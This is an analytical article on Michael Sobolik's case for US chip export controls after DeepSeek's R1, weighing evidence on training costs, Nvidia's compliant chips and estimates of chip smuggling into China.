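# Michael Sobolik on DeepSeek and US chip export controls

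## DeepSeek R1, the chip rules and Sobolik's public record

Michael Sobolik is an American analyst of US-China relations who works with the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He wants the US government to keep China from getting advanced AI chips. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, started a long argument in Washington over whether US limits on chip sales were working. Sobolik believes that they were and that Washington should tighten them.

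The limits are export controls, rules under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bans sales of listed goods abroad or requires a license for them. An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Developers need these chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. "Compute" means the amount of calculation available to a developer, which depends on the number and power of its chips.

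### The release of R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Six months earlier, few people in the West outside the AI world had heard of the company, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. R1 is a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps tend to improve its answers to hard problems in mathematics and programming. Matt Sheehan pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that OpenAI had pioneered this kind of model only the year before.

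It also appeared to have done so cheaply. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had published in December 2024 with a reported training cost of about $5.6 million. Allen, a CSIS analyst, later told Congress that this figure covered only the final training run. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the fall in technology stocks to the apparent drop in training costs and the low prices DeepSeek charged for R1.

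Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost 17 percent of its share price on Monday 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Quartz described the loss of nearly $600 billion in value as a record for a US company. *DeepSeek*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reconstructed the investors' reasoning. If a Chinese newcomer working mostly with second-rate chips could match the Silicon Valley giants, the giants were perhaps buying far more hardware than they needed, and Nvidia and the wider American AI industry were worth less than their share prices implied. Prices partly recovered later that week.

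Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that the market had misunderstood R1 and that AI would continue to depend on Nvidia's chips (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his position has a sound technical basis. A model that works through a long chain of steps does more calculation for each answer, so the need for inference chips can grow even as training becomes cheaper. Much of the later dispute over exports was about chips for inference.

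R1 raised doubts about export controls for the same reason it raised doubts about Nvidia's share price. It seemed to show that good models do not require a great deal of advanced hardware, and chip controls can slow a rival only if they do. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after the release, argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese AI, because scarcity was teaching Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. By contrast, Allen said in a report that Michigan Public (2025) carried on 28 January that it was too early to call the controls a failure, since DeepSeek could have bought all its chips before the restrictions began to have an effect. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had spoken in 2023 of a stockpile of some 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that was by then on the control list.

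In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group described the two options this left Washington. The government could declare the policy a failure and move to a "sliding scale", letting American companies sell China products a certain distance behind the best, in the hope of keeping Chinese buyers dependent on American technology. Or it could keep the existing limit and enforce it harder, which Rhodium calls "freeze-in-place". Sobolik firmly favors keeping the limit.

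### The rules and the chips

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that both exceeded a set threshold for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of exchange mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly share results. Nvidia's leading product that year, the H100, was well over both limits.

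The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under only one. It made the H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 but keeping nearly all of the H100's processing power. Developers who spread a training run over many H800s lost some time in communication between chips, but could recover part of it through careful programming. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called the H800 a slightly modified H100 in *The H20 Problem* and said Nvidia could sell it for nearly seven months before the US government stepped in. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of about 2,000 H800s.

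In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by dropping the test of link speed and judging chips on processing power alone, using a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. It added a second measure, the score divided by the area of the chip, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limits by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The H800 failed the new test, so Nvidia designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 at which the next band of restrictions began.

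| Chip | Processing score under the 2023 rule | Link speed | Memory | Could Nvidia sell it to China on 20 January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB per second | 80 GB, read at 3.35 TB per second | No, not since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB per second | 80 GB, read at 3.35 TB per second | No, not since October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB per second | 96 GB, read at 4 TB per second | Yes |

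The H20's score for processing power is about 15 percent of the H100's, and anyone training a large model would much prefer the H100. But the 2023 test did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has, with a faster connection to the processor.

The memory matters because a language model writes one small piece of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Each step requires little arithmetic, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. An H20 can beat an H100 at this part of inference, but it is slower at processing a long question before answering, which requires more computation. So when DeepSeek released a model that depends heavily on inference, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy was well suited to inference.

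### Sobolik's career

Sobolik studied political science at Texas A&M University and took a master's degree in international affairs at its Bush School. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's profile *Michael Sobolik*, he was a legislative assistant in the US Senate from 2014 to 2019, where he worked for Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. In September 2019 he joined the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow in Indo-Pacific studies. He ran its program on security in the region and, according to AFPC's *Michael Sobolik*, hosted its podcast on great power competition.

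The Naval Institute Press published Sobolik's book, *Countering China's Great Game: A Strategy for American Dominance*, in 2024. It is mainly about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad. His official Hudson Institute biography gives his specialties as geopolitics, net assessments (comparisons of two rivals' strengths and weaknesses) and competitive strategies. It also lists testimony before several congressional committees, including the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

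Hudson Institute's biography of Sobolik listed him as "Senior Fellow" in mid-2026. By early December 2026, the page for its event *Countering Communist Cyborgs* (2025) labelled him "Senior Fellow (Nonresident)", although the event description on the same page still had "Senior Fellow". Most likely, he moved to a nonresident post in the second half of 2026 and Hudson updated the label across its site. He was a senior fellow there when he wrote the pieces most relevant here.

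### His statements, in order of date

Sobolik moderated a Hudson Institute event on human rights policy toward China on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell. His earliest known remark on DeepSeek was a post on 1 February praising Texas for its recent decision to ban DeepSeek's app and several other Chinese apps from government devices. Texas was the first state government to act against DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). Within a week, two members of Congress, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, were preparing a similar ban for federal devices.

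Such a ban addresses the risk that a Chinese company collects data from officials' phones. It doesn't address how DeepSeek got its computing power, and a person could support it while thinking the chip controls a complete failure. Sobolik's documented argument on chips dates from mid-2025. He may have spoken about chips earlier, since the available archive of his posts is incomplete, but the later texts are poor evidence of what he thought in the week of R1's release. His main Hudson report that spring, *Stop Giving Beijing an Advantage Through TikTok*, was about a different Chinese app.

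Sobolik's first long statement is *Embodied AI*, a Hudson Institute policy memo of July 2025. Most of it is about AI that acts on the physical world, as in robots, drones and self-driving cars. Sobolik treats progress in AI as the product of chips, electricity and talent, and describes US strategy as an attempt to win on chips. He judges the export controls "largely successful", citing Liang's statement that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He wants Congress to require location trackers on AI chips, partly because of smuggling, and the administration to restore controls on the H20. US officials had reversed a restriction on that chip on 14 July, the day before Hudson's launch event, and the memo includes a note that it was updated to reflect the decision.

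In the memo, Sobolik also treats DeepSeek itself as a threat. He objects that R1 censors answers about Xi Jinping, China's zero-COVID policies, Beijing's position on the war in Ukraine and the government's control of the internet. If such models spread around the world, he argues, Beijing will control much of what people can learn about China. He notes that General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had announced plans to put R1 into cars they make with Chinese partners, and he calls for sanctions on DeepSeek to stop this. He does not discuss R1's efficiency, which had alarmed the markets, or whether it weakens the case for controls. The memo also contains nothing on what the model cost to train or how well it performed against American models.

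Later in July he signed a letter from former officials and national security specialists to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) appears to cover this letter. The signatories wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, and that Chinese labs had tried to order it in bulk after DeepSeek's breakthrough. This explicitly connects R1 to the chip rules. Reasoning models had made inference more valuable, so a chip that the 2023 rule treated as harmless had become worth controlling.

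Sobolik developed the point in an August 2025 article for The Dispatch, *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, after Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China in return for a payment to the government. He used Liang's remark again, dating it to 2023, whereas the memo dates it to 2024. Both dates are before R1 existed, which limits what the remark can prove about R1. The article also discusses the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and cites XSimVerse, a Chinese product for military uses such as drone training. Sobolik describes XSimVerse as fully integrated with DeepSeek's model.

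Sobolik goes too far in the article when he calls the H20 Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference. The comparison with the H100 is defensible for the reasons given above, but Nvidia was already selling other customers its newer Blackwell chips and the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H20. For his argument, it is enough that the H20 was better than anything Chinese companies could buy at home, which he also asserts, citing a warning to Lutnick from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee.

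Sobolik has held the same position since. In *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, a 2026 reply in the *Wall Street Journal* to an opponent of new chip legislation, he defended limits on high-end chip exports, arguing that China had already used American chips for military training. That June he appeared at a Hudson event on export controls with Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast. In August 2026 the Civitas Institute published his essay "America's NIMBY Problem with China: Open Models, Closed Minds". Open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, are those whose parameters anyone may download and run.

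## Whether R1 showed that the export controls had failed

In his Hudson Institute memo, Sobolik calls the controls "largely successful" and briefly explains why. He names three inputs to AI progress (chips, electricity and talent) and says Washington has chosen to compete on chips. Chinese data centers mostly run on American chips, so the restrictions hurt, and Chinese executives have admitted it. He concludes that American chipmakers still have the upper hand, partly because of the controls.

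R1 cast doubt on whether having better chips means having better models, though it never threatened the American lead in chips. Sobolik doesn't list better training methods separately. They presumably come under talent, and in The Dispatch he grants that Beijing has many advantages in talent and energy. His argument therefore depends on how far talented engineers can make up for missing chips, which he doesn't discuss.

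He also doesn't say what success would mean. If the aim was to stop China from building a model close to the best American ones, the controls failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition for American high school students, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. R1 did worse on a test of factual recall, scoring 30 percent to o1's 47. But if the aim was to make such models slower and more expensive to build, and to limit how many people could use them, R1's scores can't show whether the controls failed.

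### What Chinese executives said

Sobolik relies mainly on Liang, who said that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. The remark comes from an interview that the Chinese business outlet Waves published in July 2024 and the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated. The memo dates it correctly, but the Dispatch article gives the wrong year. According to Business Recorder, Liang had also given Waves an interview in 2023, which may explain the error.

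The interviewer had asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, and Liang was explaining why it didn't need to. Elsewhere in the interview, he said China also lagged because its companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people for innovation. He estimated that they needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. Allen's CSIS report cites Liang for a computing penalty of two to four times and attributes it to the H800, but in this interview, at least, Liang was talking about methods.

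Liang's remark is good evidence that he felt short of chips in mid-2024. But DeepSeek released V3 five months after the interview and R1 a month after that, so the shortage didn't stop it from making R1. At most, the remark suggests that the company would have done more with better hardware.

A later remark by Liang would support Sobolik's argument better. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang was one of nine people who spoke at a closed meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. The Wall Street Journal reported that Liang told the meeting the American chip restrictions were a bottleneck. By then he knew what R1 could do. But the report is a second-hand account of a private meeting, and a founder talking to the premier has reason to stress a problem that the state might help solve. Sobolik doesn't cite the remark in either text.

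The most direct support came a year after he wrote, in the minutes of a May 2026 investor meeting, which leaked that July. In them, Liang attributed every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals to computing power. Zhang notes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes. The minutes also contradict half of the 2024 remark, since money had become a problem too. Liang told the investors that China puts less capital into AI, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as today's biggest even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

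Sobolik also cites Wang Qi, a vice president of Tencent, who in April 2025 called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the "most severe problem". But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had "a pretty strong stockpile of chips", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. In November 2025, as Sun reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost, Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for its own use but that the shortage was slowing its cloud business, which rents out computing power. Reuters' *Tencent's Strong Growth Constrained by AI Chip Shortage* (2025) attributed the shortage to Chinese as well as American restrictions. Lau's account and Wang's may both be true, since Lau had shareholders to reassure and a company short of chips can put its own models ahead of its customers.

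Chinese companies' actions are better evidence than their executives' statements. Lim (2024), in *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, described companies limiting access because they had too few chips. When users rushed to R1, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new sign-ups. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of computing capacity. In June 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed a report that a shortage of H20s had delayed R1's successor, R2, and was affecting users who ran R1 on that chip. Liang was also unhappy with R2's performance, so the shortage may not have been the only reason for the delay. These cases support Sobolik's premise that the controls limit Chinese compute, particularly for inference.

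### The count of data centers

Sobolik's only numerical evidence for the effect of the controls is a count of AI data centers. He writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operated 87 as of June 2025, while Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei operated 39.

Sobolik's count of data centers doesn't measure compute, because one data center may hold a few thousand chips and another a few hundred thousand. In early 2025 the largest AI cluster in the world was xAI's in Memphis, with 200,000 H100s. The count excludes it because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not one of Sobolik's three American companies. It also excludes Meta and the Chinese company ByteDance. America's lead in compute could easily be larger than 87 to 39.

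The count also comes from a single date, and crediting the controls with the gap requires knowing how large it was before October 2022. The Dispatch article gives figures for several years. China opened eight AI data centers in 2021, had added 18 more by the end of 2022, and added another 44 in 2024. Sobolik uses these numbers to show how heavily China is investing in AI with military uses. But if a count of data centers can show that the controls worked, a building boom after they began should count against them.

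Allen makes a better argument about cause when he writes that leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centers as American ones did before the controls. If so, much of the present gap opened afterwards. The controls are probably part of the reason, although the surge in American spending after ChatGPT would have widened the gap anyway.

### What V3 and R1 cost to train

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is an estimate based on rental prices. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching V3 to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

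DeepSeek said that this figure excludes its earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of the chips, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. Allen told Congress that the figure excludes the final adjustments too, but DeepSeek's table includes them, at $10,000.

The number of hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama's training at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is also about 11 times V3's total, so V3's use of fewer parameters per token could explain most of the difference. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3 and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

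DeepSeek first gave a figure for R1 itself in September 2025, after Sobolik had published both pieces. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Of those hours, 101,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental version, 41,000 on R1, and 5,000 on preparing training examples. The figure excludes trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Together, V3 and R1 took about 2.94 million GPU-hours and $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for only 5 percent. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek, had written in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that going from V3 to R1 had probably been very cheap.

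If so, the controls should be judged by V3, which depended on the H800, rather than by R1. Anyone with a model as good as V3 could have added the reasoning stage with a few hundred chips, and no export rule could reliably keep so few chips out of a large country.

### Training V3 on H20s

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in their RAND commentary that the Commerce Department understood its mistake over the H800 within about a month but took a year to correct it. A faster correction would have left DeepSeek with the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing power than the H800.

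V3's training run used 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The same run would take 6.7 times as long on 2,048 H20s, or about 380 days.

| Training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Number of chips | Time on H800s | Time on H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 2,048 | 57 days | 380 days |
| R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 | 512 | 12 days | 80 days |

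The calculation assumes that DeepSeek would have run the same program on the same number of chips, and that both kinds of chip reach the same share of their top speed. The second assumption slightly underrates the H20, which has faster links and larger memory. The estimate for R1 is probably much too high, because in R1's kind of training the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is inference, which the H20 does well.

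DeepSeek could also have used more chips. About 13,700 H20s would have finished training V3 in the original 57 days. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also had a stockpile of 10,000 A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H800's speed, and might have run at half that because it can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up V3's training. Even so, all 10,000 working together could in principle have trained V3 in about ten weeks.

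So better rules in 2022 would probably not have prevented V3, but they would have made it more expensive and slowed the research leading up to it even more. Allen estimates that DeepSeek ran hundreds of experiments before the final run. If each had taken several times as long, the lab could have tried far fewer ideas in a year.

### The debate of early 2025

Other writers had worked through most of these questions months before Sobolik's memo. In the Brookings piece, John Villasenor had argued that scarcity was making Chinese engineers more efficient. He warned that once China also makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. He was partly right about scarcity, since DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide delays in communication between chips, the H800's weak point.

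That shows the controls influenced what DeepSeek worked on, but not that they made DeepSeek faster overall. Lin and Heim replied that if having less compute led to better ideas, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. Allen pointed out that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls, and he asked how far ahead China might be without them. Villasenor doesn't answer that question in his article. Sobolik doesn't respond to the argument about scarcity, but he describes Beijing as following a "low-energy/low-cost strategy" to make up for its lack of compute. So he accepts that scarcity changed Chinese behavior, but he sees the change as a second-best option.

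Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued more modestly that Washington may be able to restrict China's hardware but "cannot control the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers". Sobolik would have trouble disagreeing, since he has conceded China's strength in talent. But he draws the opposite lesson from it, that if compute is the one input in which America is clearly ahead, America should guard it. This is a reasonable argument for having controls, but it isn't evidence of how well they have worked.

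Amodei thought that commentators had misread DeepSeek's low costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. Lin and Heim's figures imply the same rate, with better algorithms halving the compute needed every eight months and better hardware doubling performance per dollar every two years. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Given the trend and his judgment that V3 was about a factor of two worse, Amodei would have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much. By this reckoning, DeepSeek was on the trend at best. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but Allen, who didn't, also found DeepSeek's gains consistent with earlier trends.

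Sobolik and Amodei both want strict controls, but Amodei's defense of them weakens the memo's argument. He relied on a disputed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and wrote that the company was not much more constrained by resources than American AI companies. That explains how DeepSeek could build V3 without an extraordinary breakthrough. But if a leading Chinese lab had nearly all the resources it needed in January 2025, the controls had not yet limited it much.

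Lin and Heim blamed the delay in fixing the rules, and Allen agreed that R1 largely reflected the flaws of the first package. Officials knew by December 2022 that the H800 and a similar chip, the A800, would defeat the package's purpose, former officials told Allen. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year before the fix exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. After R1, the best defense of the policy is that DeepSeek succeeded with hardware the current rules forbid. Sobolik doesn't make this argument or mention the H800 in either text, perhaps because a year of nearly unrestricted sales is hard to reconcile with calling the policy "largely successful".

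Allen also expected less from the policy than Sobolik does. Even if Washington enforces the controls well, he wrote, they can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to smuggle chips and make its own. He expected their main effects to come later, as American companies moved to larger clusters of newer chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) took the same view ten days after R1's release, arguing that the controls had not yet had time to "fully bite". It also quoted the same remark by Liang. Of the early responses, it is the closest to Sobolik's, but it defends the controls on the basis of their future effects, while Sobolik claims that they had already succeeded.

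Some evidence now suggests that the effects did grow. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3's performance to be close to that of American models seven to ten months older. In the leaked minutes from 2026, DeepSeek says it is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has about a twentieth of their computing power. If both estimates are roughly right, the gap has widened, as the defenders of the controls predicted. But one estimate comes from a competitor and the other from unconfirmed minutes, and they may not measure the gap in the same way.

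## How Chinese companies obtained Nvidia chips

Sobolik sees smuggling as the main weakness of the controls. In the Hudson Institute memo, he writes that China's data centers are "generally reliant on US chips" and that Beijing "relies on smuggled chips". He says the Chinese Communist Party brings them in through front companies and transshipment (sending goods through a third country to hide their destination). He adds that several US administrations have failed to enforce the rules, and that law firms "routinely advise their clients to violate these laws".

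His remark about relying on smuggled chips is part of an argument about dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in Nvidia's products. China refines nearly all the world's supply and could severely restrict American chip production by withholding it. Sobolik thinks Beijing is not yet in a position to do so, because it would lose its own supply of smuggled chips. His argument depends on smuggling being large-scale, since Beijing would be unlikely to hold back to protect a small supply.

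These claims are about China as a whole. Sobolik doesn't say which chips DeepSeek used to train R1, and he doesn't mention smuggling in his article for The Dispatch. He never claims that smuggled chips produced the model, though readers may infer it if they read his warnings about smuggling and R1 together.

### The four routes

Some Chinese companies bought their chips before any ban. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many at the time. Such purchases broke no rules, and they slow the effect of new controls because the chips keep running for years.

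Nvidia also designed chips to comply with the rules, including the H800, the H20 and the A800, a modified A100. Officials who wrote the 2022 rules expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop anything better. They didn't know that Nvidia could alter a finished chip. Its chips contain electrical fuses for switching off defective parts, and CSIS learned from industry sources that Nvidia blew some of these fuses on A100s to slow their connections to other chips. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Sales of these chips point to a gap in the rules that stricter enforcement could not have closed.

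Smuggling points to weak enforcement, but it also depends on what buyers can get legally. According to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites, the A800 and H800 were so close to the original chips that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell them. In late 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still thought the volume was fairly low. Journalists found widespread smuggling in 2024, after BIS had restricted those two chips as well.

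Finally, a Chinese company can rent chips in a data center abroad and use them over the internet. *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that this was lawful in mid-2025 unless the company was on a US trade blacklist or the exporter knew the chips would help develop weapons of mass destruction. The rules governed where a chip went more than who used it, and Washington did not move to restrict renting until November 2026. Sobolik's closest comment on the subject is his warning that America's AI partnership with Abu Dhabi could give China access to high-end chips.

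### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s. When it published R1's training figures in September 2025, it also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s used to train R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect.

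Both companies had reasons to give this account whether or not it was complete. The H100 has never been legal to sell in China, so DeepSeek would have admitted to a breach of US law if it had said it used H100s. DeepSeek's engineering is better evidence. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, observed that many of the company's methods are ideal for chips with slow links. A team with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to develop those methods. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V3 on H800s, but it may also have owned other chips, and some Chinese media reported that R1 was trained on H100s.

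The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chip holdings comes from SemiAnalysis. On 31 January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100", the figure some people had claimed. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s, and CSIS gives SemiAnalysis's figure for H20s as 30,000. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

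On these figures, only one Hopper chip in five was an H100, the one type that Nvidia could never sell to China. But an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's processing power, so the whole stock would equal roughly 24,500 H100s, and the actual H100s would supply about two-fifths of that total. If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia sold most of DeepSeek's chips lawfully, but smuggling added a lot of processing power.

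The estimate is hard to check because it relies on anonymous industry sources. NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from a University of Virginia research institute, called the reports of 50,000 chips "unsubstantiated". Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's training compute out of its paper to avoid revealing how many chips it had. DeepSeek eventually published a small figure, but it came from the company itself, so it doesn't settle how many chips DeepSeek owned.

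In April 2025 the House select committee that Moolenaar chairs said that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and might have evaded the controls to get them (Claims Journal, 2025). The committee took this figure from SemiAnalysis, which had estimated 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s, so it doesn't corroborate the SemiAnalysis estimate.

The House Select Committee on the CCP was also careful in its summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), writing that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted". A chip restricted in April 2025 may have been legal when DeepSeek bought it, as H800s once were, and the government had restricted the H20 only that month. In a later report, the committee dropped these qualifications and wrote that its 2025 investigation had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from training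 on restricted chips.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official declined to say whether it had succeeded. Three other people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had H100s that it obtained after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI startup had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia said its review showed that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Singapore had charged three men with fraud that February in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

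DeepSeek probably did have some H100s, since SemiAnalysis, the official and Reuters' other sources all say so. Nobody has shown publicly how many it had or what it used them for. Smuggled chips aren't needed to explain R1, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 lawful H800s, four times as many as it says R1 required. Extra chips would have been more useful for earlier experiments and for serving users than for the final training runs.

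Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on 28 January 2026 to attack Nvidia, but his letter also makes smuggling look less important to V3 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He says that Nvidia's own records show its staff helping DeepSeek to train more efficiently on H800s. In them, Nvidia credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and gives the same number of GPU-hours that DeepSeek had reported for V3, though it may have copied that number from DeepSeek's paper. Moolenaar acknowledges that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. If his account is right, DeepSeek got much of V3's efficiency from legally available chips and lawful help from American engineers.

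The evidence that DeepSeek used banned chips is stronger for its later models. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and that smugglers had brought them in through countries where their sale was legal. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the sources were unnamed. Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, which were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). This would support Sobolik's general claims about smuggling, but it isn't evidence about R1, which came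 out more than a year earlier.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by a plausible volume for each, and both numbers are uncertain.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, has a newer estimate of chip smuggling. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI used two methods, adding up the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted outside China and estimating how many chips sellers inside China handled. These gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to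 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 452,000. The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for the Chinese side of the trade.

Epoch AI's estimate for the foreign end depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases account for about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers assumed these were 10 to 80 percent of the total, with a central guess of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also lowered the estimate to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China.

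Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total, and neither has been proved in court. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a company that was sending them on to China. That figure covers everything the buyer purchased. Prosecutors say most of those servers went to China, and specifically claim that $510 million worth did in April and May 2025. The other case, reported by Bloomberg, involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which appears to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

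| Case | Amount at issue | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | $2.5 billion in servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | Indictment |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents | Press investigation |
| California company owner | More than $300 million in servers | Arrest and federal accusation |
| Nvidia manager and eight others, Taiwan | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Criminal charges |
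| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100-equivalents | Plea deal |

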